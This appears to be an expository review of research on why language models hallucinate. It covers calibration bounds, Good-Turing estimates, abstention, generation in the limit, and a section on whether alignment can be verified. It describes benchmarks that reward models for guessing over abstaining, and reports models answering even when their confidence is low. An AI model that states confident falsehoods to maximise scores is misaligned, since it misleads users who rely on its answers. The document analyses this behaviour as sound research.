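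*Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the exponential-time hypothesis. If the refutation holds, every lower bound that assumed the hypothesis loses its premise, including some on the time needed to train networks with one hidden layer. The result that training Blum and Rivest's tiny network is NP-complete does not depend on the hypothesis.

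The claimed refutation has had no practical effect so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a draft that ChatGPT wrote with prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, uses the claimed refutation to attack structured LWE on ordinary computers. The attack takes 2^(O(N/√log N)) time, where N measures the size of the encoded problem, and √log N only reaches 10 when N is about 2¹⁰⁰.

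### Is human-like behaviour one of the hard cases?

Iris van Rooij and colleagues' 2024 argument that learning human-like behaviour is intractable defines success very generously. An engineer may use any learning method and draw as many examples as she likes of situations paired with human behaviour. She succeeds if she produces a program, no longer than some limit K, that behaves in a human-like way noticeably more often than random choice would.

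The proof relies on a theorem by Shuichi Hirahara about labelled strings of bits. Suppose that either some program of length at most K gets every label right, or every such program does practically no better than chance. Hirahara proved that telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. If the engineer had a fast method that always worked, someone could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour, run her method, and test the resulting program on fresh examples. The program would beat chance in the first case but not in the second, so her method would solve an NP-hard problem quickly. Most theorists believe this is impossible, even for algorithms that make random choices.

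The proof covers only methods that work on every distribution a computer can sample efficiently, a gap that Guerzhoy pointed out. If the result applied to human behaviour, perfect data would not be enough for even slight success.

He sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. Someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to prove theorems about it, and to account for a learner's *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well. A learner whose bias suits human behaviour could do well on that behaviour and still fail on Hirahara's strings.

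The low standard for success also counts against van Rooij and colleagues' conclusion. For the distributions in the proof, even predicting better than chance is infeasible to learn. Language models predict human writing far better than chance, so human writing is evidently not like those distributions. Parts of it could still be hard to learn, but showing this would take a different argument.

### Questions every model gets wrong

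Ziwei Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that every computable language model must hallucinate, however much time and data it has. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) give a short proof by *diagonal argument* in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. They list all the models as h₀, h₁, h₂, … and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂, …, then define the "true" answer to each question sᵢ as something other than what hᵢ answers. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question, and a computer can work out the true answers by running the models.

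Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model errs on infinitely many questions, but their proof assigns question k to model k mod (k + 1). That is always model k, so each model still gets only one question. Assigning the questions to model 0, then to models 0 and 1, then to models 0, 1 and 2, and so on, would fix the proof.

The diagonal argument's weakness is that it fixes the models first and then constructs a truth that they get wrong. If we fix a computable truth first, some program computes it and so answers every question correctly. So the argument doesn't show that models must be wrong about history or medicine.

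The halting problem asks whether a given program will ever finish running, and its answers don't depend on the models. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program answers this question correctly in every case. Mohsin and colleagues show that a model that always answers yes or no must make infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could store the correct answers to those questions in a table and use the model for the rest, which would solve the halting problem. They add that users ask such questions, for example whether a loop in their code will terminate.

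Infinitely many mistakes can still be very rare. If questions are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a model that errs only on the perfect squares makes infinitely many mistakes, but only a million in the first trillion questions. Atsushi Suzuki and colleagues made this kind of reply in 2025. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), Bowen Xu summarises their result as a proof that the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero, given enough good data and suitable training and inference algorithms.

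Computability does not prevent a model from answering nearly all questions correctly. For any source of questions, some length limit covers 99.9% of them, and only finitely many questions are that short, so a finite table could answer them all. The table would be absurdly large, because there are about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ strings of 100 characters from a 30-character alphabet. Suzuki and colleagues therefore rebut a supposed impossibility, but they do not predict how often real models will be wrong. That depends on the statistical and computational limits on learning from a feasible amount of text, such as the calibration bound in the next section.

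Bowen Xu rejects both positions. He objects to the diagonal argument because real inputs have limited length, and because it treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer. He thinks Suzuki and colleagues' guarantee fails in an open world, where future questions need not resemble past ones, and cites Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects to be fed every morning until the day it is slaughtered. He adds that a second model that filters out errors doesn't solve the problem, because it also has to generalise. He is right that past data can't guarantee future accuracy, but that is much weaker than a proof that errors will happen, and it doesn't show how often they would.

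### What abstention changes

A system that is allowed to decline questions can avoid false answers by declining all of them. In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) therefore asks how many questions a system can answer if it must never be wrong. In this paper, a system is *sound* if none of its definite answers is false, and it *covers* a set of questions if it gives a definite answer to every one.

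For example, suppose a system has to report whether a program prints "yes" or "no" when given its own text as input. The system always finishes, and it may answer "yes" or "no" or abstain. We can then write a program P that takes any text and runs the system on it. P prints "no" if the system answers "yes", and prints "yes" otherwise.

When P receives its own text, it prints "no" if the system answers "yes" and "yes" if the system answers "no". A sound system therefore has to abstain, in which case P prints "yes". The question then had a definite answer, which anyone could have found by running P. So no system that always finishes can be sound and also give a definite answer for every program that prints one of the two words.

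Imamura's own example is mathematical proof. In any consistent formal theory strong enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, no system that always finishes can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one. He presents this as a consequence of classical theorems, which he also extends to idealised systems more powerful than any computer. But in some areas of mathematics, such as arithmetic with addition and no multiplication, an algorithm can settle every statement.

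A system with no time limit could settle every provable or refutable statement by searching through all possible proofs, but its search would never end on statements that are neither. A practical compromise is to search proofs up to some length limit and abstain if none settles the statement. If the theory is consistent, such a system never mislabels a provable or refutable statement, and it covers more of them as the limit rises. Imamura's theorem implies that no computable rule for setting the limit will cover them all. He adds that the theorem is a worst-case result, not an estimate of how often real models hallucinate.

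### Can anyone verify that a system is aligned?

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects many similar arguments from work on verifying AI systems. For example, no algorithm can decide, for sufficiently general programs, whether an action will cause harm. Given any program Q, we can build an agent that runs Q and then does something harmful. The agent causes harm if and only if Q halts, so a perfect harm detector would solve the halting problem.

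This rules out a detector that works on every possible agent, but an engineer can build an agent that is easier to check. For example, the agent could stop Q after a million steps and choose its actions from a short approved list. Programmers already design some ordinary software to be easier to check. In 2009 a team proved that seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code, meets its specification. They could do so because they designed the kernel with the proof in mind.

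The better argument against verification is about trained networks, because their weights come from training and aren't designed to be easy to check. Verifying a single forward pass is decidable when the input length is limited, since the number of possible inputs is finite. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs of 1,000 tokens, which is far too many to test.

In *The Alignment Trap*, Jasper Yao argues that checking safety over all inputs is coNP-complete. A single harmful input refutes a claim of safety, but a true claim may have no short proof. The standard way to show this kind of hardness is to build a network that behaves harmfully exactly when its input satisfies a given logical formula. The network is safe only if no input satisfies the formula, and no known method can check this efficiently for every formula. Großmann cites related results for other networks,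 including one kind of simplified transformer.

Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions. He claims that nobody can give a general guarantee for a system in open-ended use, which is reasonable if "general" means a procedure that works on whatever network training produces. But the theorems do not show that the networks developers train are hard to verify, or that developers couldn't train ones that are easier to verify.

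Yao makes a further argument that depends less on complexity theory. As systems become more capable, they could cause worse accidents, so society will tolerate a smaller chance of one. He says a highly capable system would need an error rate of 10⁻⁹ or less. With random testing alone, it takes about three billion tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion. The tests would also have to resemble real use. Knowledge of how a system works could reduce the number of tests needed.

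His central "Enumeration Paradox" is much less convincing. He argues that developers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for good behaviour, but that safe training requires examples only a complete list could provide. The same reasoning would imply that no model can learn grammar, since nobody can list all the rules of English either. Yet models do learn to write grammatical sentences, because they learn from examples how to handle cases the examples leave out. How reliably they do this for safety is an empirical question.

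## Why a calibrated base model produces false statements

Even a base model with unlimited computing power that has learned only from true text will produce false statements if its probabilities match those of the text. The obstacle is statistical, because training text leaves out many facts, and no amount of calculation can recover an arbitrary fact from text that doesn't contain it. Diagonal arguments also cover models with unlimited computing power, but they don't show how often a model will be wrong. The calibration bound does, at least for some kinds of facts.

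A calibrated base model produces false statements because pretraining rewards it for predicting text. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well, but a program that writes whole sentences by following such suggestions will describe events that never happened.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

Suppose a training set contains ten statements of people's birthdays. Four give Ana's, three give Ben's, and Chloe, Dev and Eve have one each. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next statement from the same source will be about someone new. The *Good-Turing estimate* of this probability, which goes back to Alan Turing, is the share of statements about people who appear exactly once. Here it is 3/10.

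This works because any one of the ten statements can be treated as the next one seen after the other nine. It would be new if it gave Chloe's, Dev's or Eve's birthday, and not otherwise, so a statement chosen at random has a 30% chance of being new. Strictly, this estimates the chance after nine statements rather than ten, but the difference is small. With n statements, the estimate is too high by at most 1/n on average.

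Ten items are too few for a reliable estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) combines older results into a guarantee that holds for n independent items from any source. With 99% probability, the estimate is within 1/n + 2.42√(ln(400)/n) of the true missing mass. For a million items, this margin is about 0.6 percentage points.

### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a calibrated model produces false statements at a rate close to the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. Their setting is deliberately favourable to the model. The training documents are independent samples from a source that never changes, each document contains at most one fact, and every fact is true. The model generates text without a prompt.

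Calibration here applies to whole statements, not tokens. A model is calibrated if the statements to which it gives any particular probability have that same probability, on average, under the source. For example, if a calibrated model gives each of 1,000 statements a probability of 0.01%, and no other statement has that probability, the source must produce a statement from this group 10% of the time, although it may produce some of them often and others never.

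The theorem also makes two assumptions about facts:

- *Sparsity*: there are many more plausible false statements than true ones.
- *Regularity*: given the training data, every statement that is not in it is equally likely to be true, and has the same expected probability in the source.

Under these assumptions, with n training documents and a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / falsehoods) − 7/√n.

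The singleton rate is the Good-Turing estimate, and miscalibration measures how far the model is from being calibrated, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose half of all reports about people's lunches appear once, there are a million documents, and false reports outnumber true ones by a billion to one. The last two terms then come to about 0.7 percentage points, so a calibrated model hallucinates at least 49.3% of the time when it writes about lunches. If there were only 300 false reports for each true one, the bound would be uninformative.

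If the missing mass is 30%, the source repeats statements from the training data 70% of the time. A model that only repeated those statements would do so 100% of the time, so it would be miscalibrated by about 30 percentage points. A calibrated model has to give at least about 30% of its probability to statements that are not in the training data. Nearly all of these are false, and the model cannot distinguish the true ones, so almost all of that 30% goes to falsehoods.

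Real facts are rarely as patternless as regularity requires. Kalai and Vempala therefore also prove a version of the bound in which some unseen statements can be up to r times as likely as the average one. This multiplies the term for facts and falsehoods by r. If many people eat the same lunch every day, r is so large that the bound is useless. The bound should be weak in this case, because a model can learn those people's habits and make fewer mistakes about them.

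The theorem does not imply that a model will be wrong about facts that follow rules, such as 572 < 120,523, or facts that appear repeatedly in the training data. Most references to published papers do appear repeatedly, on their authors' web pages, in CVs and in several indexes, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may cause these errors, which would make them avoidable in principle.

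Collecting more text doesn't necessarily lower the singleton rate, because new text also brings new one-off facts. In many collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicates from training data, which can turn a repeated fact into a singleton.

### From checking statements to generating them

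Kalai and colleagues later derived the bound from a more general result, which relates a model's error rate to how well the same model could answer "Is this statement valid?" The general result also covers prompts and answers of "I don't know". Nature published a revised version of the work as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

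Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The test for the classifier takes half its statements from the source, all of them valid, and half uniformly at random from E. To use the language model as a classifier, accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and reject it otherwise. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

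Here δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model and the source produce statements above the threshold.

Suppose there are ten equally common true statements and 1,000 false ones, and the training data contains seven of the true ones. The model gives each of those seven a probability of 10% and spreads the remaining 30% evenly over the other 1,003 statements, at about 0.03% each. The threshold is 0.1%, so the classifier accepts the seven and rejects everything else. Its only mistakes are on the three unseen true statements, which make up 30% of the valid half of the test, so the classifier's error rate is 15%. The model and the source both produce the seven familiar statements 70% of the time, so δ is zero. The theorem therefore gives a minimum of 30% − 1% = 29% for the model's error rate, which is actually 29.9%.

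The proof considers statements above and below the threshold separately. Each false statement above the threshold adds 1/(2|E|) to the classifier's error rate, because half of the test is spread evenly over |E| errors. The model gives each of these statements a probability above 1/|E|, so each adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the true statements it rejects. If the source produces these with probability b, they add b/2 to the classifier's error rate. The source produces only true statements, so b is also the total probability it gives to everything below the threshold. The model gives the same statements a total probability of at least b − δ. At most |V|/|E| of this is on true statements, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least b − δ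 − |V|/|E|, is on false statements. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

The argument makes no assumptions about the network or about predicting one token at a time. Anything that makes valid statements hard to recognise, such as missing data, limited expressivity or computational difficulty, also leads a calibrated model to generate errors.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate limited expressivity with old *trigram* models, which predict each word from the previous two. Such a model must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way. If the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", and the two prompts are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time.

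"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The model got it wrong because it receives the word as a few tokens instead of eight letters, not because the answer is missing from the data. DeepSeek-R1, which can reason in writing, spelled the word out and counted one D.

### Why pretraining tends to make a model calibrated

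A model that only repeats its training data, or one that always answers "I don't know", never produces a false statement. The theorem allows for such models because they are badly miscalibrated. If the model in the example above produced only its seven familiar statements, they would make up 100% of its output and 70% of the source's. That difference makes δ equal to 30 percentage points, so the bound falls below zero.

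Such models are also poor predictors, which is why pretraining tends not to produce them. Kalai and colleagues show that if δ is not zero, a very simple adjustment would lower the loss. Multiply the probability of every statement above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Let P be how often the source produces statements above the threshold, and Q how often the model does. The adjustment changes the average loss by

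−P log s + log(1 + (s − 1)Q).

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is Q − P, and its absolute value is δ. For example, if Q is 0.8 and P is 0.7, the slope is 0.1, so making s slightly smaller than 1 reduces the loss. If a network is flexible enough to make this adjustment and has reached a minimum of the loss, its δ must therefore be zero.

The loss in this argument is the average over new text from the source. A model can keep lowering its loss on the training set by memorising it, so a model trained many times on the same text may become overconfident about that text.

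The condition on δ is easy to meet because it concerns a single threshold. Even a model that gives every string the same probability meets it. Evidence that real base models are calibrated is encouraging but indirect. OpenAI found that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test and became less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala point out that calibration on multiple-choice answers differs from calibration on generated statements. The latter is hard to measure because the same fact can be worded in many ways.

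### A worked example with birthdays

Kalai and colleagues apply the general theorem to questions whose answers are random and unrelated to one another, such as people's birthdays. Each answer is one of 365 dates, and the source sometimes gives "I don't know" instead, which also counts as valid. Some people come up much more often than others. The singleton rate is the number of people whose birthday appears exactly once, divided by the number N of training items. With 99% probability,

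error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The fraction 2/364 compares the two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", with the 364 wrong dates. The next term allows for chance variation in the training sample. The constants are the same in the 2025 preprint and in *Nature*. The number 35 is 6 ln 300 (about 34.2) rounded up, according to the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

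If the singleton rate is 20%, the bound depends heavily on the amount of data:

| Training items N | Allowance for chance | Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 90.3 points | No bound |
| 10⁶ | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 10⁸ | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.2 points | 19.3% |

The bound first rises above zero at about 330,000 items. With less training data, the theorem cannot guarantee that a model makes any errors, but the model may still make as many.

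The proof shows why more computing power does not help. Since the birthdays are independent, we can treat the ones missing from the training data as if they were drawn at random after training. Whichever dates the classifier accepts for a person whose birthday is missing, it is wrong half the time on average. Twice its error rate is therefore about equal to the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates well.

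The bound also could not be much higher. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that answers "I don't know" as often as the source does. Otherwise, it gives the correct birthday for anyone whose birthday it has seen and a random date for everyone else. With 10⁸ items and a singleton rate of 20%, its error rate is at most 20.1%.

The 20% figure is an illustration, not a measurement of any real training set. The resulting error rate is an average that weights each question by how often it appears in the training data. A calibrated model could always be right about Einstein, whose birthday appears many times, and nearly always wrong when it names a date for someone whose birthday it has never seen. Users who ask mostly about obscure people would see an above-average error rate. Kalai and colleagues add that errors in the training data would probably raise the rate further.

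### Where computational hardness enters

The birthday bound involves no computational difficulty, but the general theorem can also apply to errors that arise because a problem is hard to compute. Kalai and colleagues give the example of training text that contains questions of the form "What is the decryption of h?", each followed by the correct message. The text was written by someone with the secret key, which the model doesn't have.

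If the cipher is secure, no efficient classifier can reliably distinguish the right message from a random one. Suppose the language model, used as a classifier, is right less than (1 + β)/2 of the time, so that β = 0 means it does no better than guessing. Then the model's rate of false decryptions is at least

1 − β − 2/(|M| − 1) − δ,

where |M| is the number of possible messages. For messages of 20 bits and a classifier that is right less than 50.5% of the time, this is about 99% less miscalibration.

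A learner with unlimited computing power could usually work out the right message by trying every key until one fits the examples, which it could not do for a missing birthday. The errors here therefore come from limited computing time, not limited data. A model could still avoid them by always answering "I don't know", but the source never gives that answer, so such a model would have a δ of 1.

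Something similar can happen in ordinary text when a very large number is followed by its prime factors. The writer may have started with the factors and multiplied them, which is easy, while the model has to predict the factors from the product. Such text is rare, so it probably adds little to a base model's overall error rate.

### Experiments on singletons and miscalibration

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested these relationships on models whose training data they fully controlled. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each training statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often facts were repeated, and the share of false statements rose roughly linearly with it, from about 0% to about 50%.

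The bound for a perfectly calibrated model would be close to 100%, but it is lower for less calibrated models. These models became less calibrated as the singleton rate rose, so 50% doesn't necessarily contradict the bound. Miao and Kearns use the theorem as a guide to what should affect hallucination and don't check the inequality itself.

They then deliberately miscalibrated the models while keeping the singleton rate fixed. In a training set of 5,000 statements, they gave extra weight to 312, or about 6%. This halved the rate of false statements in some cases. The effect eventually disappeared as they gave extra weight to more of the data, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

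They also fine-tuned four small transformers on invented biographies. For T5-Small, with a singleton rate of 27.65%, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times in the last part of training. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy on particular facts stayed about the same as before the repetition, but it would have kept improving without the repetition.

This result doesn't directly apply to today's leading language models. T5 has an encoder, while those models are decoder-only, like the two GPT-2 models in the same study. Repeating examples late in training made the GPT-2 models hallucinate more. Repeating them at the start reduced hallucinations by only 8–10%, and repeating them at both stages didn't help any model in the study.

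These differences are compatible with the theorem, which implies that a model with few hallucinations must be miscalibrated, but not that miscalibration will reduce hallucinations. A model that assigns too much probability to falsehoods is also miscalibrated. Miao and Kearns think their method works by shifting probability towards facts the model has learned well, but warn that the model may then state the repeated facts too often.

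### Saying things that are not in the training data

Giving up calibration is not enough to avoid falsehoods. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, replace calibration with a simpler property, the model's *innovation rate*, which is the probability that it produces a statement not in its training data. All the training data is true in this setting, so a model with an innovation rate of zero never hallucinates.

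A model that gives positive probability to any statement outside its training data almost always has some chance of producing a falsehood. Suppose there are at most K facts in total, and let U be the set of statements that are not in the training data. Suppose also, as in Kalai and Vempala's theorem, that all the statements in U are equally likely to be true. Each is then true with probability at most K/|U|, so any unseen statement the model might produce is false with probability at least 1 − K/|U|.

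The same reasoning gives a rate. With probability at least 1 − ε,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(ε|U|)).

With 1,000 facts, a million unseen statements and ε = 1%, the factor in brackets is 0.9. A model that generates an unseen statement 30% of the time therefore hallucinates at least 27% of the time, whether or not it is calibrated.

A weaker version of Kalai and Vempala's theorem drops the assumption that unseen statements have equal expected probabilities, but it gives no bound once the training set is large enough. This left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava show, without the extra assumption, that a model with a given innovation rate must keep hallucinating however much data it has. But when they express their result in terms of missing mass, the guarantee is about K times weaker. With K = 1,000 facts and a missing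 mass of 30%, it ensures only that a calibrated model innovates at least about 0.03% of the time.

The conclusion that a model must either repeat itself or hallucinate holds only for facts that follow no pattern. A model that has learned to add can produce correct sums it has never seen, and paraphrasing a known fact does not produce a false statement. The framework also counts any statement the source could never produce as a hallucination, even a true one.

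Das and Srivastava tested the idea on simple models that predict each word from up to six previous ones, trained on 2,350 customer reviews. Human and AI judges decided whether each output could be a review. The share of outputs that failed closely followed the innovation rate. But the judges assessed whether the text made sense as a review, so the experiment provides little evidence about false claims in fluent text.

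### Generation in the limit

Theorists have also studied a setting without probabilities, in which a generator must avoid errors but doesn't have to match how often things occur. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced this model, called *language generation in the limit*, in 2024, and *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes it. An adversary chooses a target language, which is an infinite set of strings, from a collection the algorithm knows. The adversary then reveals the language's strings one at a time. After each one, the algorithm must output a string the adversary hasn't revealed yet. The algorithm succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to the target language.

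Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some algorithm succeeds for every *countable* collection, one whose languages can be put in a numbered list. This was surprising because, for many such collections, no algorithm can identify the target language.

For example, suppose the target is either all positive whole numbers, or all even numbers together with the odd numbers up to some limit. The examples seen so far always fit both kinds of target, so the algorithm can never be sure which is correct. It can still avoid errors by naming only even numbers, but if the target is all positive whole numbers, it then leaves out half of the language.

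At any point, a model that can produce large odd numbers may be wrong, and one that can't may omit much of the language. This is the conflict between validity and breadth. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Alkis Kalavasis and others showing that, for many collections of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce invalid strings or fail to cover the full range of valid ones.

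The conflict is milder if breadth means the share of the language that the algorithm produces over all time. In the example, the algorithm could name one new odd number each time the adversary reveals an odd number. It would then make only finitely many mistakes if the language's odd numbers stop at some limit, and would keep producing odd numbers forever if they don't. Kleinberg and Fan Wei proved that for every countable collection, an algorithm can make finitely many mistakes and still produce at least half of the language by density. No algorithm can guarantee more, because strings the adversary has already revealed don't count toward the algorithm's share.

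Panigrahi and colleagues studied algorithms that may keep making mistakes forever, but only at a limited rate. They found a strict hierarchy in which, for every rate above zero, some collection allows that rate but no lower one. For example, some collection allows an error rate of 10% but not 9%. Even a rate of zero is a weaker requirement than making finitely many mistakes, because mistakes can continue forever while becoming ever rarer. They also found collections for each combination of error rate and breadth, where accepting more errors doesn't allow more breadth.

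All these collections are uncountable. Programs can be numbered, so the languages they can recognise are countable, and each of these collections must include languages that no program can recognise. The hierarchy therefore doesn't predict an error rate for any real language model. The positive result for countable collections is no more practical, because it sets no limit on how long the algorithm takes to stop making mistakes.

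The far end of the hierarchy contains a collection for which an adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string. The birthdays of an endless list of people would have this property. The adversary can choose each birthday to differ from the algorithm's guesses so far, and reveal it before the algorithm has tried every date. The algorithm has no safe statements to fall back on, like the even numbers, and it cannot answer "I don't know" because the rules require a new statement at every step.

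## How truthful a model can be once it may decline to answer

A deployed assistant can answer "I don't know" instead of making a statement. The calibration bound still applies, but it subtracts a term for miscalibration, and a model that declines the right questions is miscalibrated enough for this term to cancel the rest of the bound.

For example, suppose the training text includes a date whenever someone's birthday comes up, and 20% of birthday questions concern people whose birthday the model never saw in training. After post-training, the assistant answers "I don't know" for those people and gives the right date for everyone else, so it makes no errors. All its responses are above the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' theorem. Those responses occur only 80% of the time in the source, which never contains "I don't know". The miscalibration δ is therefore 20 percentage points, which cancels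 the 20% of facts missing from training.

Pretraining tends to remove this kind of miscalibration, but post-training has other objectives. Developers can fine-tune a model on examples of declining to answer, or use reinforcement learning to penalise false answers, and both can move the model away from the distribution of the pretraining text. The usual penalty for drifting from the earlier model limits this change but doesn't prevent it. Kalai and colleagues write that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated".

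In a blog post for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues correctly say that hallucinations are not inevitable, since models can abstain. It is harder to say how many correct answers a model has to give up to avoid the false ones.

### Two kinds of calibration

In the theorem, calibration means how well a model's probabilities match the frequencies of texts. The word can also mean that a model's *stated confidence* is accurate, so that 80% of the answers it labels 80% certain are right.

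Suppose a base model has never seen Farid's birthday. When asked for it, the model produces one of 365 dates, each about equally often. This predicts text well, because a document about Farid's birthday would contain a date. But the date the model gives is almost certainly wrong, and it gives no sign of doubt. An assistant might instead reply that it doesn't know, and that any particular date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Documents rarely contain such a reply, so the assistant is badly calibrated as a predictor of text, but its stated confidence is accurate.

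A model can state its confidence accurately and still give false answers. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, also measures how far models' stated confidence is from their accuracy. Kalai and colleagues note that most models have an error above 70% on this measure. They point out that a model could get a perfect result by answering every question wrongly with 0% stated confidence. Such a model would still mislead users who ignore low-confidence warnings.

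It can be easier for a model to recognise that it can't answer a question than to answer it correctly. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a small model with no ability in Māori, which can decline every question in that language, whereas a model with some ability has to work out how confident to be about each question.

### Why guessing wins on most tests

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing an unknown birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point more on average than abstaining. On any question with a finite list of possible answers, one of which is correct, at least one answer must have some chance of being right, so guessing it scores higher on average than abstaining, however unsure the model is.

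Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" may score only 3 or 4 out of 10 because it is unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual errors gets 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues argue that these tests perpetuate hallucination after pretraining because developers use the scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms. They demonstrate the incentive to guess, but not how much of the remaining hallucination it causes.

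A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention scores 0. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − L(1 − p).

This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make a chosen confidence t the break-even point, set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t).

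For a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average. An answer with a 70% chance earns 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for a threshold of 90%. A test with threshold t can create the same incentive by giving t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer.

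No single penalty for errors suits every use, because making up what an acronym stands for does less harm than making up the load limit of a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an *open rubric*. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

### An experiment with stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues report in *Nature* that they tested this idea on four leading models using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They combined it with a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

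Without a stated rubric, this check prevented many wrong answers but also lost some right ones:

| Model | Right | Right with check | Wrong | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The percentages of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding. GPT-5's accuracy was 7 points lower, but its error rate was 30 points lower. Most users would probably welcome that tradeoff, but an accuracy leaderboard would rank GPT-5 lower because of it.

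The next table gives average scores when a wrong answer costs one point. Declining every question would score 0.

| Model | Neither | Check only | Rubric only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped all four models, and adding the check helped further. In another condition, the models were told in the rubric that abstaining earned nothing and that they should always answer. There the check raised accuracy by one or two points, but it did so by choosing the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, so the gain doesn't show that a model can abstain without losing accuracy.

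When the stated penalty was 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to decline every question. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means a model gave fewer than three right answers for each wrong one. The models must therefore have answered some questions on which their chance of being right was below the rubric's implied 75% threshold.

Kalai and colleagues also compared two smaller OpenAI models on the same questions. Without a rubric, GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% of the questions, wrong on 20.8% and declined the rest. The older o4-mini was more accurate but made far more errors, with 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. With a rubric that required both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8% and its error rate to 76.7%, while o4-mini's accuracy was 20.2%. GPT-5-mini was now answering an extra 62% of the questions and got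 fewer than one in ten of these right, so it had been declining mostly questions that it would have got wrong.

### What a hallucination rate divides by

The same results give very different hallucination rates depending on the denominator. Here are the rates for the two smaller models without a rubric:

| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 20.8% | 76.8% |
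| Questions answered | 56.5% | 78.9% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 24.8% | 96.7% |

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses the last definition and groups partial answers with abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy.

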